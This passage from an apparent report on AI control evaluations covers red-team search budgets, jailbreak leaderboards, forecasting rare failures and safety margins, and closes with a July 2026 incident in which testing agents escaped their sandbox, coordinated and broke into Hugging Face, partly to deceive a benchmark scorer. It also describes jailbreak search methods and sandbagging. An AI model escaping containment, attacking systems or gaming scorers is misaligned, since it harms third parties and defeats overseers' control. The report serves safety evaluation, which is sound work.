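An attacker that uses its full ability may still fail because it stops searching too soon. An evaluator can give it a larger search budget, often measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

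1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each independent attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000. A red team that stopped after 100 would probably report that the safeguards held, while a team with ten times the budget would probably report a failure. Success rates were much higher in a public contest that UK AISI ran with Gray Swan, where Gray Swan counted successes in roughly 1.5% to 6.5% of chats, depending on the model. At 1.5%, 46 independent attempts are enough for an even chance of at least one success.

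But p usually differs between scenarios. Suppose it is 0.1% in half of them and zero in the other half:

| Attempts per scenario | Share of scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 32% |
| 10,000 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 50% |

The curve levels off at 50%, but p depends on the attacker as well as the defence. In the remaining scenarios, p could be zero because the defence is sound, or because this attacker would never think of the attack that works, so the plateau alone doesn't show that those scenarios are safe.

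Slow progress can also look like a plateau. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) assumes that p varies between harmful requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. For large n, the share of requests still unbroken after n attempts is then roughly proportional to n^(−α), where α is smaller when more requests have a p close to zero. If α is 0.5, making ten times as many attempts reduces the unbroken share to 32% of its previous size. If α is 0.1, it reduces the share only to 79%.

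### What larger budgets revealed in AISI's tests

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that the institute and the security company Irregular ran with unusually large token budgets. In AISI's tests, which allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose above 10 million.

Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of roughly 4.6 doublings. If the trend continued, the model would need another 3.7 doublings to reach 50%, which would bring the budget to about 650 million tokens per attempt.

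Runs with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 each on average, and none cost more than $60. If no attempt succeeds, it takes 3,000 attempts to bring the upper bound on the success rate down to 0.1%, which would cost $30,000 at the average price.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to 12 models and seven benchmarks. Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempted five benchmarks in software, maths, medicine and expert knowledge, with limits of 5 to 30 million tokens. The researchers also used existing data from 71 hacking challenges, with a limit of 50 million tokens, and from The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step cyberattack, with a limit of 100 million. Models could summarise their earlier work to save space and, on the five main benchmarks, submit up to 999 answers per attempt.

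The table shows how much the larger budgets added on the five main benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Budget in this study | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
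| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the usual budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, however, a budget about 600 times the usual one added almost nothing. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak.

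Longer tasks need larger budgets. A human expert would take about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, and no model that AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who set a limit of 10 million tokens would have concluded that none of them could complete the task.

Newer models also gain more from large budgets than older ones. AISI measures this with an 80% time horizon, which is how long a task would take a human if the model can complete it 80% of the time. For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon on hacking tasks from about two hours to about 14 hours. A token limit that was adequate for an older attacker may therefore leave much more of a newer attacker's ability unmeasured.

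None of these tests included a monitor. A model can run code to check whether it works, but it usually can't check whether a monitor has become suspicious. Extra tokens will therefore probably help an attacker more with the harmful task than with avoiding detection, unless the evaluator lets it practise against the monitor.

### Longer attempts or more of them

An evaluator can spend a fixed number of tokens on one long attempt or on several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single attempt with ten attempts that shared the same total. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the budget raised the share of questions solved from 42% to 61%. On SWE-Bench Pro, it raised the share by less, from 67% to 70%, and helped only when the total was at least 23 million tokens. Below that, each attempt was too short to make much progress.

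An attack on a software project probably resembles a SWE-Bench Pro task more than an exam question, so a control evaluator should make each attempt long enough to finish before adding more attempts.

She should also record why failed attempts end. When McFadyen and colleagues told the models whether each answer was correct, 31% of the runs on SWE-Bench Pro ended because the model had given essentially the same answer at least three times in a row. Only 0.3% ended because the model ran out of tokens. On TerminalBench, the figures were 21% and 13%. More tokens would therefore have done little for the failed runs on SWE-Bench Pro, where the models had apparently stopped producing new answers, though some runs might have recovered if the researchers had not ended them for repetition.

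On The Last Ones, both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview stopped improving before they reached the token limit. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet 4.5 was not capable enough to go further, whereas Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. If a red team's attacker stops improving at a low success rate and keeps repeating itself, the evaluator should try another model or ask a person for new ideas before concluding that the defence is sound.

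### Random and expert-guided search: FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI measured how much a person's ideas can add to an automated search. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled jailbreaks from 67 components, most of them from public sources. A program chose 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500. An attack counted as a general failure of the model's safeguards if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

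| Model | General failures from 1,000 random attacks | General failures from 500 expert-guided attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The counts alone understate the benefit of human guidance, because the expert had half as many attacks. Guidance raised the success rate per attack about 12-fold against Grok 4.5 and 26-fold against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

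Timm and colleagues saved money by screening the attacks. They first tried each one on eight requests per field and dropped it from any field where it worked on fewer than four. They tested the remaining attacks on 24 more requests and then on the full set of 72. An attack that works on 75% of requests has a 97% chance of passing the first screen, compared with about 0.5% for one that works on 10%. A control evaluator could screen attacks the same way, trying them on a few short scenarios before the expensive ones.

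Random search cost an average of $58 per general failure for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the two models with no failures, Timm and colleagues give a cost of more than $14,200. This is a statistical lower bound, not the amount they spent. They are 95% confident that if a general failure exists, finding one by random search would cost at least that much. They give the same bound for biological requests to Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where random search also found no failures. The bound therefore depends more on how far they searched than on how strong a particular model's safeguards are.

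The cost estimates also depend heavily on the assumed attacker. For hacking requests to Grok 4.5, FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a cost of $24. The full report estimates $206 for an attacker who screens attacks first and wants statistical confidence that the chosen attack is reliable, and $954 for one who wants the same confidence without screening. The ranking of the models is more dependable than the dollar amounts.

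The expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random search. Across the ten combinations of field and vulnerable model, the success rates of the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.93. But the expert had to choose from the same list of components, so the test could reveal little about whether a person would find a new kind of weakness.

According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, thinks people are better at recognising patterns that work generally than hill-climbing search, which improves an attack in small steps. The leaderboard can't confirm this because its automated search chose combinations at random and did not learn from the results, so any method that avoided weak combinations would probably have beaten it. OpenAI's GPT-Red, which did refine its attacks, had a much higher success rate than the human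 competitors in the company's comparison.

Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which they consider particularly effective against the most robust models. The two zeros therefore don't show that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would resist a determined attacker. Davies, a UK AISI researcher, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that every system tested eventually failed, including some that took seven hours to jailbreak.

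### Forecasting failures that are too rare to observe

Running enough attempts to see a very rare failure soon becomes impractical, so evaluators would like to predict such failures from a small sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to do this. They start from the fact that a prompt that produced a safe answer once might produce a harmful one if the evaluator ran it again. Their method works as follows:

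1. For each test prompt, estimate the probability p that the model gives a harmful output, either by running the prompt many times or by using the probabilities that the model assigns to possible outputs.
2. Take the ten prompts with the highest values of p. In a sample of 1,000, the highest value indicates what to expect from the worst of 1,000 prompts, and the tenth highest what to expect from the worst of 100.
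3. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot the scores against the logarithm of the number of prompts. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that the points should lie close to a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

A straight line on this scale means that every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a p of 0.1% and the worst of 1,000 has a p of 1%. Then −ln p has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of two thirds, and applying that factor again gives the forecasts:

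| Number of prompts | Highest p | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | Test |
| 1,000 | 1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 12.9% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest p among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, the figure was 72%. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% would count as accurate if the true value were anywhere from 0.1% to 10%.

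The remaining forecasts could be much further off. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same set of forecasts as the earlier 72% figure, the remaining forecasts must have been off by an average factor of more than 3,000. Most of these large errors probably involved tiny probabilities, because the average absolute error was below two percentage points. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

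The forecasts can also be used to estimate the chance of at least one harmful output when the model answers each prompt once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This is the repeated-attempt formula with a different p for each prompt. Jones and colleagues found that this chance could be high even when no single prompt was likely to cause harm.

A red team could use the method to decide how to allocate its budget. Jones and colleagues forecast whether a cheap model writing many prompts or an expensive model writing fewer would find the prompt with the highest p. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common answer. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, accuracy rose to 79%.

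Estimating a very small probability p by repeatedly running the same prompt takes many runs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number of runs with importance sampling. The method steers the model towards harmful outputs so that they appear more often, then corrects the estimate for the steering.

A control evaluator could run her attacker repeatedly in each scenario, then extrapolate from the scenarios with the highest success rates. She would need at least a few successes to extrapolate from. Like the bound from zero successes, the forecast would cover only attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers that adapt, and the true risk from an adaptive attacker could be far above the forecast.

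### Many attempts in the test, perhaps one in deployment

A larger search budget makes the red team stronger but can also make the test less realistic, because the red team can study its failed attacks and try again. A deployed model may have only one attempt before its developer shuts it down, and it may get no useful feedback.

Rerunning a successful attack shows whether it worked by luck. Suppose a red team tries 1,000 attacks that each work 0.1% of the time. It has a 63% chance of at least one success, but if it reran the successful attack 50 times, the attack would most likely fail every time. An attack that works 80% of the time would succeed in about 40 of the 50 reruns. *The Great Pretender* (2026) makes a similar distinction for jailbreaks, between success in at least one of several attempts and success in all of them. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations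 for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, warn that a single success may show that a task is feasible but be little evidence of how a typical attempt would go.

If an attack succeeded only by luck, counting the scenario as broken overstates the threat from a model that gets one attempt. An attack that works reliably is dangerous no matter how long the red team took to find it, because a more capable model might think of it immediately.

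The number of attempts a deployed model gets depends on whether anyone notices its failures. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the developer detects each failed attempt with probability c and then ends the deployment. If the model keeps trying, its chance of succeeding before the developer catches it is

p / (p + (1 − p)c).

With p = 1%, this gives:

| Share of failed attempts detected | Chance that the model eventually succeeds |
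|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |

A red team with 100 free attempts would succeed 63% of the time. This figure greatly overstates the danger if the developer detects half of the failures, but is about right if the developer detects only 0.6% of them. The evaluator can estimate this detection rate, c, by checking what share of the red team's failed attacks the monitor flagged and a reviewer recognised as attacks.

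Many copies of a model may also run at the same time. If 100 copies each make one attempt before the developer can react, the chance that at least one succeeds is again 63%, provided their attempts are independent. However, copies of the same model may well choose the same attack. If that attack works for all of them or for none, 100 copies are no more likely to succeed than one.

A deployed model can also prepare without making an attempt, by comparing possible attacks in its reasoning or by learning from its ordinary work. AISI's data give some idea of how much an attacker loses without feedback on its attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting further answers raised success by 25 percentage points when models learned whether each answer was correct, but by only nine when they didn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16 points with feedback and 13 without. Even the tests without feedback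 were generous, because a run counted as successful if any of its answers was correct, whereas a model with one attempt has to choose the right answer itself.

A large search can still understate the threat if the red team keeps trying variations on the same few ideas, or if the deployed model has more tokens than the red team had. AISI mentions a model that used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software. An attacker limited to 10 million tokens would poorly represent an agent deployed on a project of that size, so the red team should have at least as many tokens per attempt as the deployed model will have for the same work.

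The evaluator may not know how many attempts a deployed model will get, so she can report the red team's success rate after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, and how often each successful attack worked when rerun. If the developer later deploys more copies, or finds that its monitor misses more failures than expected, the developer can use the rate for a larger number of attempts without repeating the whole evaluation.

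## Adding a safety margin for capability the test missed

Even a red team with a capable attacker and a large search budget may miss attacks that the deployed model would find. A safety margin allows for these missed attacks by making the deployment rule stricter. For example, if a developer will accept an attack success rate of up to 5%, the evaluator might approve the system only if the red team measured less than 1%. The gap between those two figures is the margin. Adding a margin doesn't identify the missed attacks, so the developer still won't know which safeguard to repair.

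### Safety factors in engineering

Engineers add margins too, but they usually know much more about what could go wrong. Suppose a crane lifts loads that average 20 tonnes, using cables that break at 30 tonnes on average. The safety factor is 30/20, or 1.5. If the loads and the breaking strengths are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 tonnes, a cable will break about once in 5,000 lifts. If the standard deviation of the loads is 4 tonnes instead, a cable will break about once in 80 lifts, although the safety factor is still 1.5. An engineer can choose a sensible factor because she can weigh the loads and break sample cables.

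Control evaluators have no comparable record, because nobody has a set of cases in which a scheming model got past safeguards that a red team had failed to beat. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends safety margins because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly. It also points out that older high-risk industries improved their safety practices by learning from accidents. AI developers may not be able to do the same if the first serious accident is irreversible.

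### Margins in developers' frameworks

Several AI developers have published frameworks that specify which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. The safety margins in these frameworks apply to what a model can do, such as helping someone make a weapon, not to whether a monitor would stop it. They still show how developers have dealt with the same lack of data.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) designed its tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous, with a safety margin of six times the effective compute. Effective compute is roughly the computing power needed to train an equally capable model without any improvements in technique. Anthropic would repeat the tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

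Most of this sixfold buffer covered growth in effective compute between tests. A model that narrowly avoided triggering the warning could have almost four times as much effective compute by the next test, leaving a factor of only 6/4, or 1.5, for everything else. A single improvement in prompting or tools of the size AISI cites, five- to twentyfold, could have used up the whole buffer. Anthropic reduced this risk by testing with the best techniques it knew, so the remaining margin had to cover only techniques that its testers had missed or that someone invented later.

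Anthropic also built a margin into its scoring. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, because Anthropic expected that someone could easily turn a 10% success rate into a much higher one. But this rule could still miss a model with a 10% success rate, which has a 35% chance of failing all ten tries.

According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company removed the sixfold buffer in October 2024, about a year after introducing it, because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer needed to be. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), evaluators left some "headroom" for later improvements but did not quantify it. They ran a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Anthropic used calendar time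 for the second condition because it had no good measure of how much those improvements added.

Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, moved further from fixed rules, and the July 2026 revision contains no numerical buffer either. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable. For models that might sabotage a company's work, it recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that the sabotage won't lead to a catastrophe. A good argument could include a margin, but the policy leaves its size to the people writing the report. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the extra transparency but notes that it still largely depends on self-reporting.

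A model far below a dangerous level of capability has a safety margin even if nobody has calculated it. In a comment on the post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team acknowledged "significant under-elicitation" in the company's tests, but thought the risk was low because the models were so far below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across.

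That kind of margin shrinks as models improve. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the highest level of cyber capability in its framework. OpenAI could act on that possibility without first showing that Astra had reached that level. An evaluator can apply the same principle to safeguards by treating them as inadequate until the evidence rules out an unacceptable attack success rate.

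OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that deliberately underperform, or sandbag. If a model does this, OpenAI plans either to find an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging or to use a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored without it. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

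OpenAI also described any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model might do in real use. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the whole point of such tests is to establish an upper bound. Both points are right, and adding a safety margin is one way to get from the lower bound to an upper bound, but only if the evaluator has a reason for the margin's size.

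Google DeepMind's framework, as it stood in 2024, relied on early warnings. As Barnett and Thiergart explain, evaluators look for a precursor, an easier capability that should appear before the dangerous one, and the developer uses the time between the two to prepare. This safety margin is too small if the dangerous capability follows sooner than expected, and there is no margin if both appear together. Better elicitation could eliminate the margin by improving performance on both at once. In a control evaluation, success against a deliberately weakened monitor could serve as a precursor, but a new strategy might defeat the weakened monitor and the real one at the same time.

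A safety margin also has to be measured from a defined limit. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. If a developer hasn't said whether it would accept a success rate of 1% or 10%, outsiders can't tell how much margin it has left.

### Applying a margin to a success rate

An evaluator could simply add a few percentage points to the measured rate, but an increase from 1% to 6% is a much greater change in the attacker's chances than one from 50% to 55%. The log-odds, or logit, scale that Panfilov and colleagues used takes this into account. If m is the margin, then

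logit(adjusted rate) = logit(measured rate) + m.

This is the same as multiplying the odds of success by e^m. A measured rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. A margin of 2 multiplies the odds by 7.4, which gives

7.4 / (7.4 + 99) ≈ 7%.

A margin of 3 multiplies them by 20.1 and gives about 17%.

Suppose the developer will deploy the system only if the adjusted rate is at most 5%. The last column below gives the number of independent attacks that would all have to fail to show, with 95% confidence, that the measured rate is low enough.

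| Margin | Adjusted rate when the measured rate is 1% | Highest measured rate that meets the 5% limit | Failed attacks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 5% | 59 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 1.9% | 157 |
| 2 | 7% | 0.71% | 423 |
| 3 | 17% | 0.26% | 1,145 |

With a measured rate of 1%, the developer can deploy the system at a margin of 1 but not at 2 or 3. The decision changes at a margin of about 1.65. With a measured rate of 0.5%, a margin of 2 raises the rate to 3.6% and a margin of 3 raises it to 9%, so the developer can deploy at a margin of 2 but not at 3.

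A margin also increases the number of attacks the test needs. The 300 failed attacks in the first section put an upper bound of about 1% on the red team's success rate. A margin of 2 raises this bound to 7%, so 300 attacks would be too few to justify deployment even though none succeeded. The evaluator has to apply the margin to the upper bound rather than to the observed rate of 0%, because multiplying odds of zero by any number gives zero.

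### How large should the margin be?

Converting several results from earlier sections to log-odds shows how much a test might miss. The last column shows what a measured rate of 1% would become after each gain.

| What changed | Success rate before and after | Gain in log-odds | 1% would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the MELON defence | 76% to 95% | 1.8 | 6% |
| A token budget of 50 million instead of 2 million, in AISI's example | 5% to 30% | 2.1 | 8% |
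| A more capable attacker, predicted with the equation of Panfilov and colleagues | 1% to 12% | 2.6 | 12% |
| New scaffolding for GPT-4 Turbo in CyberSecEval 2 | 5% to 71% | 3.8 | 32% |

These gains make margins of 2 and 3 look reasonable, but the gains are not a representative sample. Researchers are more likely to report a large improvement than a negligible one, and larger token budgets added almost nothing on some of AISI's benchmarks. Only the MELON result comes from an attack on a defence, so the other gains could overstate how much capability a control evaluation misses.

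*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) uses public results to illustrate how much of its score on a coding benchmark a model might keep if testers omitted some form of elicitation. The estimates are 53% with poorer scaffolding and 69% with missing tools, but the results compared also came from different models, so part of each loss may be due to the weaker model. The paper also reports a 2024 finding by METR that, on some tasks for AI agents, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between versions of a model. That supports having a safety margin, but evaluators still have to decide how large it should be for their own tests.

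She can get better evidence by measuring her own team's shortfall. In the earlier example of a locked attacker, the team recovered a success rate of 26% from a model that could reach 40%, a shortfall of about 0.6 in log-odds. If she repeats the exercise with different locks set by different colleagues, she will learn the average shortfall and how much it varies. She could also ask a new red team to repeat old evaluations with better models and tools, then record how far each success rate rises.

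An Anthropic plan could provide similar information about misuse by people. The company wants its internal red team to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined, who are outsiders paid to report flaws. Until the internal team reaches that level, a safety margin could be based on how far its measured results fall short of theirs.

### A strategy that always works

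Even a good record of past shortfalls can lead to a bad margin if the evaluator uses the average. Imagine that a developer has ten systems and that the original red team measured a 1% success rate against each of them. A stronger team later repeats the evaluations. Against nine systems it does slightly better and succeeds 3% of the time, a gain of 1.1. Against the tenth it discovers a new strategy and succeeds 99% of the time, a gain of 9.2. The average gain is

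(9 × 1.1 + 9.2) / 10 ≈ 1.9.

With a margin of 1.9, each system has an adjusted rate of about 6%. A developer with a limit of 5% would reject all ten, including the nine where the true rate is 3%. With a margin of 1.1, which is right for those nine, the developer would accept all ten, including the one that fails almost every time. No single margin separates the tenth system from the others, because the original red team got the same result for all of them.

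If the new strategy succeeded every time, no finite margin would be enough, because the log-odds of 100% are infinite.

A safety margin is better suited to gradual shortfalls, such as attacks that would have been a little more reliable with better tools. It offers little protection against a strategy that nobody considered. To reduce that risk, the evaluator could fund a second red team that uses different methods, or the developer could limit how much damage one successful attack can do.

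### Allowing for the same weakness twice

A margin can also be too large because the evaluator has already corrected for some of the capability the test missed. Suppose an unaided red team succeeds in 0.2% of attempts, and the evaluator believes the deployed model would have ten times the odds of success. The deployed model would then succeed in about 2% of attempts, which is within the 5% limit.

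To make up for the red team's weakness, she tells the team which actions an auditor will check, though the deployed model could not find this out. She also gives it far more practice against the monitor than the model could get. Together these advantages multiply the team's odds of success by nine, so it now succeeds 1.8% of the time. If she then also multiplies the odds by ten, the adjusted rate is about 15%, and the developer rejects a system that was good enough.

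She mistakenly applies a margin meant for the unaided team to the aided team's results. The full margin was ln(10), or 2.3, and the extra advantages already account for ln(9), or 2.2, of it. She needs to add only the remaining 0.1, which brings the estimate back to 2%.

The evaluator can subtract a red team advantage from the margin only if the deployed model won't have it too. Giving the red team a description of the monitor doesn't reduce the margin needed if the model could also find that description. The same is true of a token budget that the model will also have.

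Adding up separate margins can also overstate the total. Gringras and Salahshoor note that elicitation factors interact and can compensate for one another. For example, better scaffolding may help an attacker less once it has a large token budget, because both let it recover from the same mistakes. The evaluator can avoid overstating the total by measuring the improvements together.

Some evaluators will reply that they would rather count a weakness twice than miss it, because rejecting a safe system wastes money and delays useful work, while approving a dangerous one could lead to a disaster. If the second error is 100 times as bad as the first, the developer should reject the system whenever the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 1/101, or about 1%.

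This is a good argument for caution, but the developer may have chosen a 5% limit rather than 20% for this reason. An evaluator who then enlarges the margin on the same grounds counts the harm of a disaster twice. Rejecting a safe system can also create risks. Anthropic argues in its current policy that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. That argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep building, but it does mean that an excessive margin isn't automatically safer.

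People may also stop taking a margin seriously if it keeps rejecting systems that seem safe. Anthropic anticipated this in its 2023 policy, which said that if a warning turned out to be overly conservative, the company would design new tests and update the policy before it resumed training. But a developer has the strongest incentive to find a warning overly conservative when the warning is delaying a product.

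### Stating what each margin covers

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by listing the ways in which the red team may fall short and deciding on an allowance for each before she sees the results. For a coding agent watched by a monitor, the list might look like this:

| Possible shortfall | What the test already does about it | Remaining margin |
|---|---|---|
| The red team doesn't know how the monitor works | Gives the team a description that the agent could also find | 0 |
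| The agent may make more attempts than the red team | Measures success after as many attempts as the agent could make | 0 |
| The attacking model may not use all its skill | Trains the attacker, then checks the method on locked models | 0.6 |
| Better tools may appear before the next evaluation | Nothing, but the evaluation will be repeated in six months | 1.0 |
| The agent may find an entirely new strategy | Uses a second red team | No reliable figure |

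The two margins add up to 1.6, which raises a measured rate of 1% to 4.8%, just within the limit. The 0.6 comes from a measurement, but the 1.0 is a judgement about the next six months. If the evaluator had chosen 1.1 instead of 1.0, the adjusted rate would have been 5.2% and the developer would have had to reject the system.

She should therefore also report that the decision changes at a total margin of 1.65. A reader who expects tools to improve faster can then see, without repeating the evaluation, that the system would fail. The last row of the table needs a written explanation of which strategies the red teams tried and how different those strategies were, since increasing the other margins wouldn't make up for a strategy that both teams missed.

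## What the July 2026 Hugging Face incident showed about test assumptions

An evaluator could choose a safety margin more confidently if she had a record of AI agents getting past safeguards that had passed a test. In one such case, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped from their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

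A red team usually plays a single attacker with one assigned harmful goal, in an environment that the evaluators trust to contain it. In July, the agents escaped, worked together and chose to attack another company without being told to. Ajeya Cotra, a specialist who helped investigate the incident for METR, titled her personal account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

### From a request for help to an attack

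The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified flaw to break into software and retrieve a "flag", a string that proves it got in. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. OpenAI intended them to work separately and without internet access.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could read it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including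 the main coordinators, stopped running for reasons the investigators could not determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

OpenAI detected the activity only on 19 July, by which time agents had also gained control of one of its own research clusters. It traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents a day later.

### Agents that did not stay apart

OpenAI already had evidence that its agents could communicate with each other. During a training run on 12 May, an agent left a note asking others for a missing file. Later that month, an internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company failed to act on several such signs. When the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, the leaders who handled it did not know how significant the messages were. OpenAI closed the routes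 it knew about and resumed testing, but by 8 July agents were communicating again.

Control evaluators should treat an escape during training as a successful attack, even though no red team was involved. They should also test a repaired safeguard against new attacks before relying on it.

A small test might not have revealed the problem. The 1,200 agents on the message board would be 6% of a run of 20,000, and far fewer agents started a board than joined one. Suppose one agent in 5,000 would start one. The chance of seeing this at least once is

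1 − 0.9998^300 ≈ 6%

in a test with 300 agents, but

1 − 0.9998^20,000 ≈ 98%

in a run with 20,000. A developer that tests a few hundred agents and then runs tens of thousands may therefore see the behaviour for the first time in the larger run.

More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours before the attack began took part in it. The usual formula for repeated attempts treats each agent as a separate trial, so if no agent could succeed alone, it gives a zero chance of success for any number of agents. But a group can still succeed if one agent finds a weakness, another works out how to use it and others continue from there.

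Wijk and colleagues think the July agents, by working together, reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long run. They are less sure how much cooperation helped overall, because the agents also got in one another's way and never found a general method of deceiving the scorer. A red team that tests one agent at a time would miss both the benefits of cooperation and the ways agents interfere with each other.

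Pooling work also changes the search budget the red team needs. The agent that opened the board handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The newcomer then assigned work to hundreds of other agents. If deployed agents can share results like this, the evaluator has to give the red team as many tokens as the whole group has, which may be many times what one agent can use.

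Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help other agents. OpenAI trained GPT-Red to make its own attack succeed, so its training didn't reward sacrificing an attempt to help another copy. A control evaluation with several attackers should reward the group's success and specify what happens when the monitor catches one of them. If the developer would shut down only that copy, the test should let the others continue and use what they learned from its failure.

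### A motive that came from a mistake

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. Within hours, agents with impossible tasks worked out how to produce the correct flags anyway. But after reading the benchmark's paper, they believed a scorer would examine their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped records held by Hugging Face would help them deceive the scorer.

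OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check. The agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks, so the attack could not have improved their scores. An evaluator who tried to predict attacks from what the agents stood to gain would have had no reason to include this one.

Early accounts, including Fortune (2026) on 29 July, gave the simpler explanation that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. In its August account, OpenAI still put more weight on the search for answers, but it also described agents that continued the attack because of the imagined scorer days after they had found the correct flag. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read much of the material, and they warn that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. Their finding on motive is therefore somewhat uncertain, but in both their account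 and OpenAI's, the agents were trying to pass the test and nobody had assigned the attack.

The best way to prevent this behavior depends on what the agents wanted. If they wanted answers, OpenAI could have reduced the temptation by removing tasks that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 198 of the 898 tasks and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. If the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, explaining the scoring rules might have been enough, if the agents believed the explanation.

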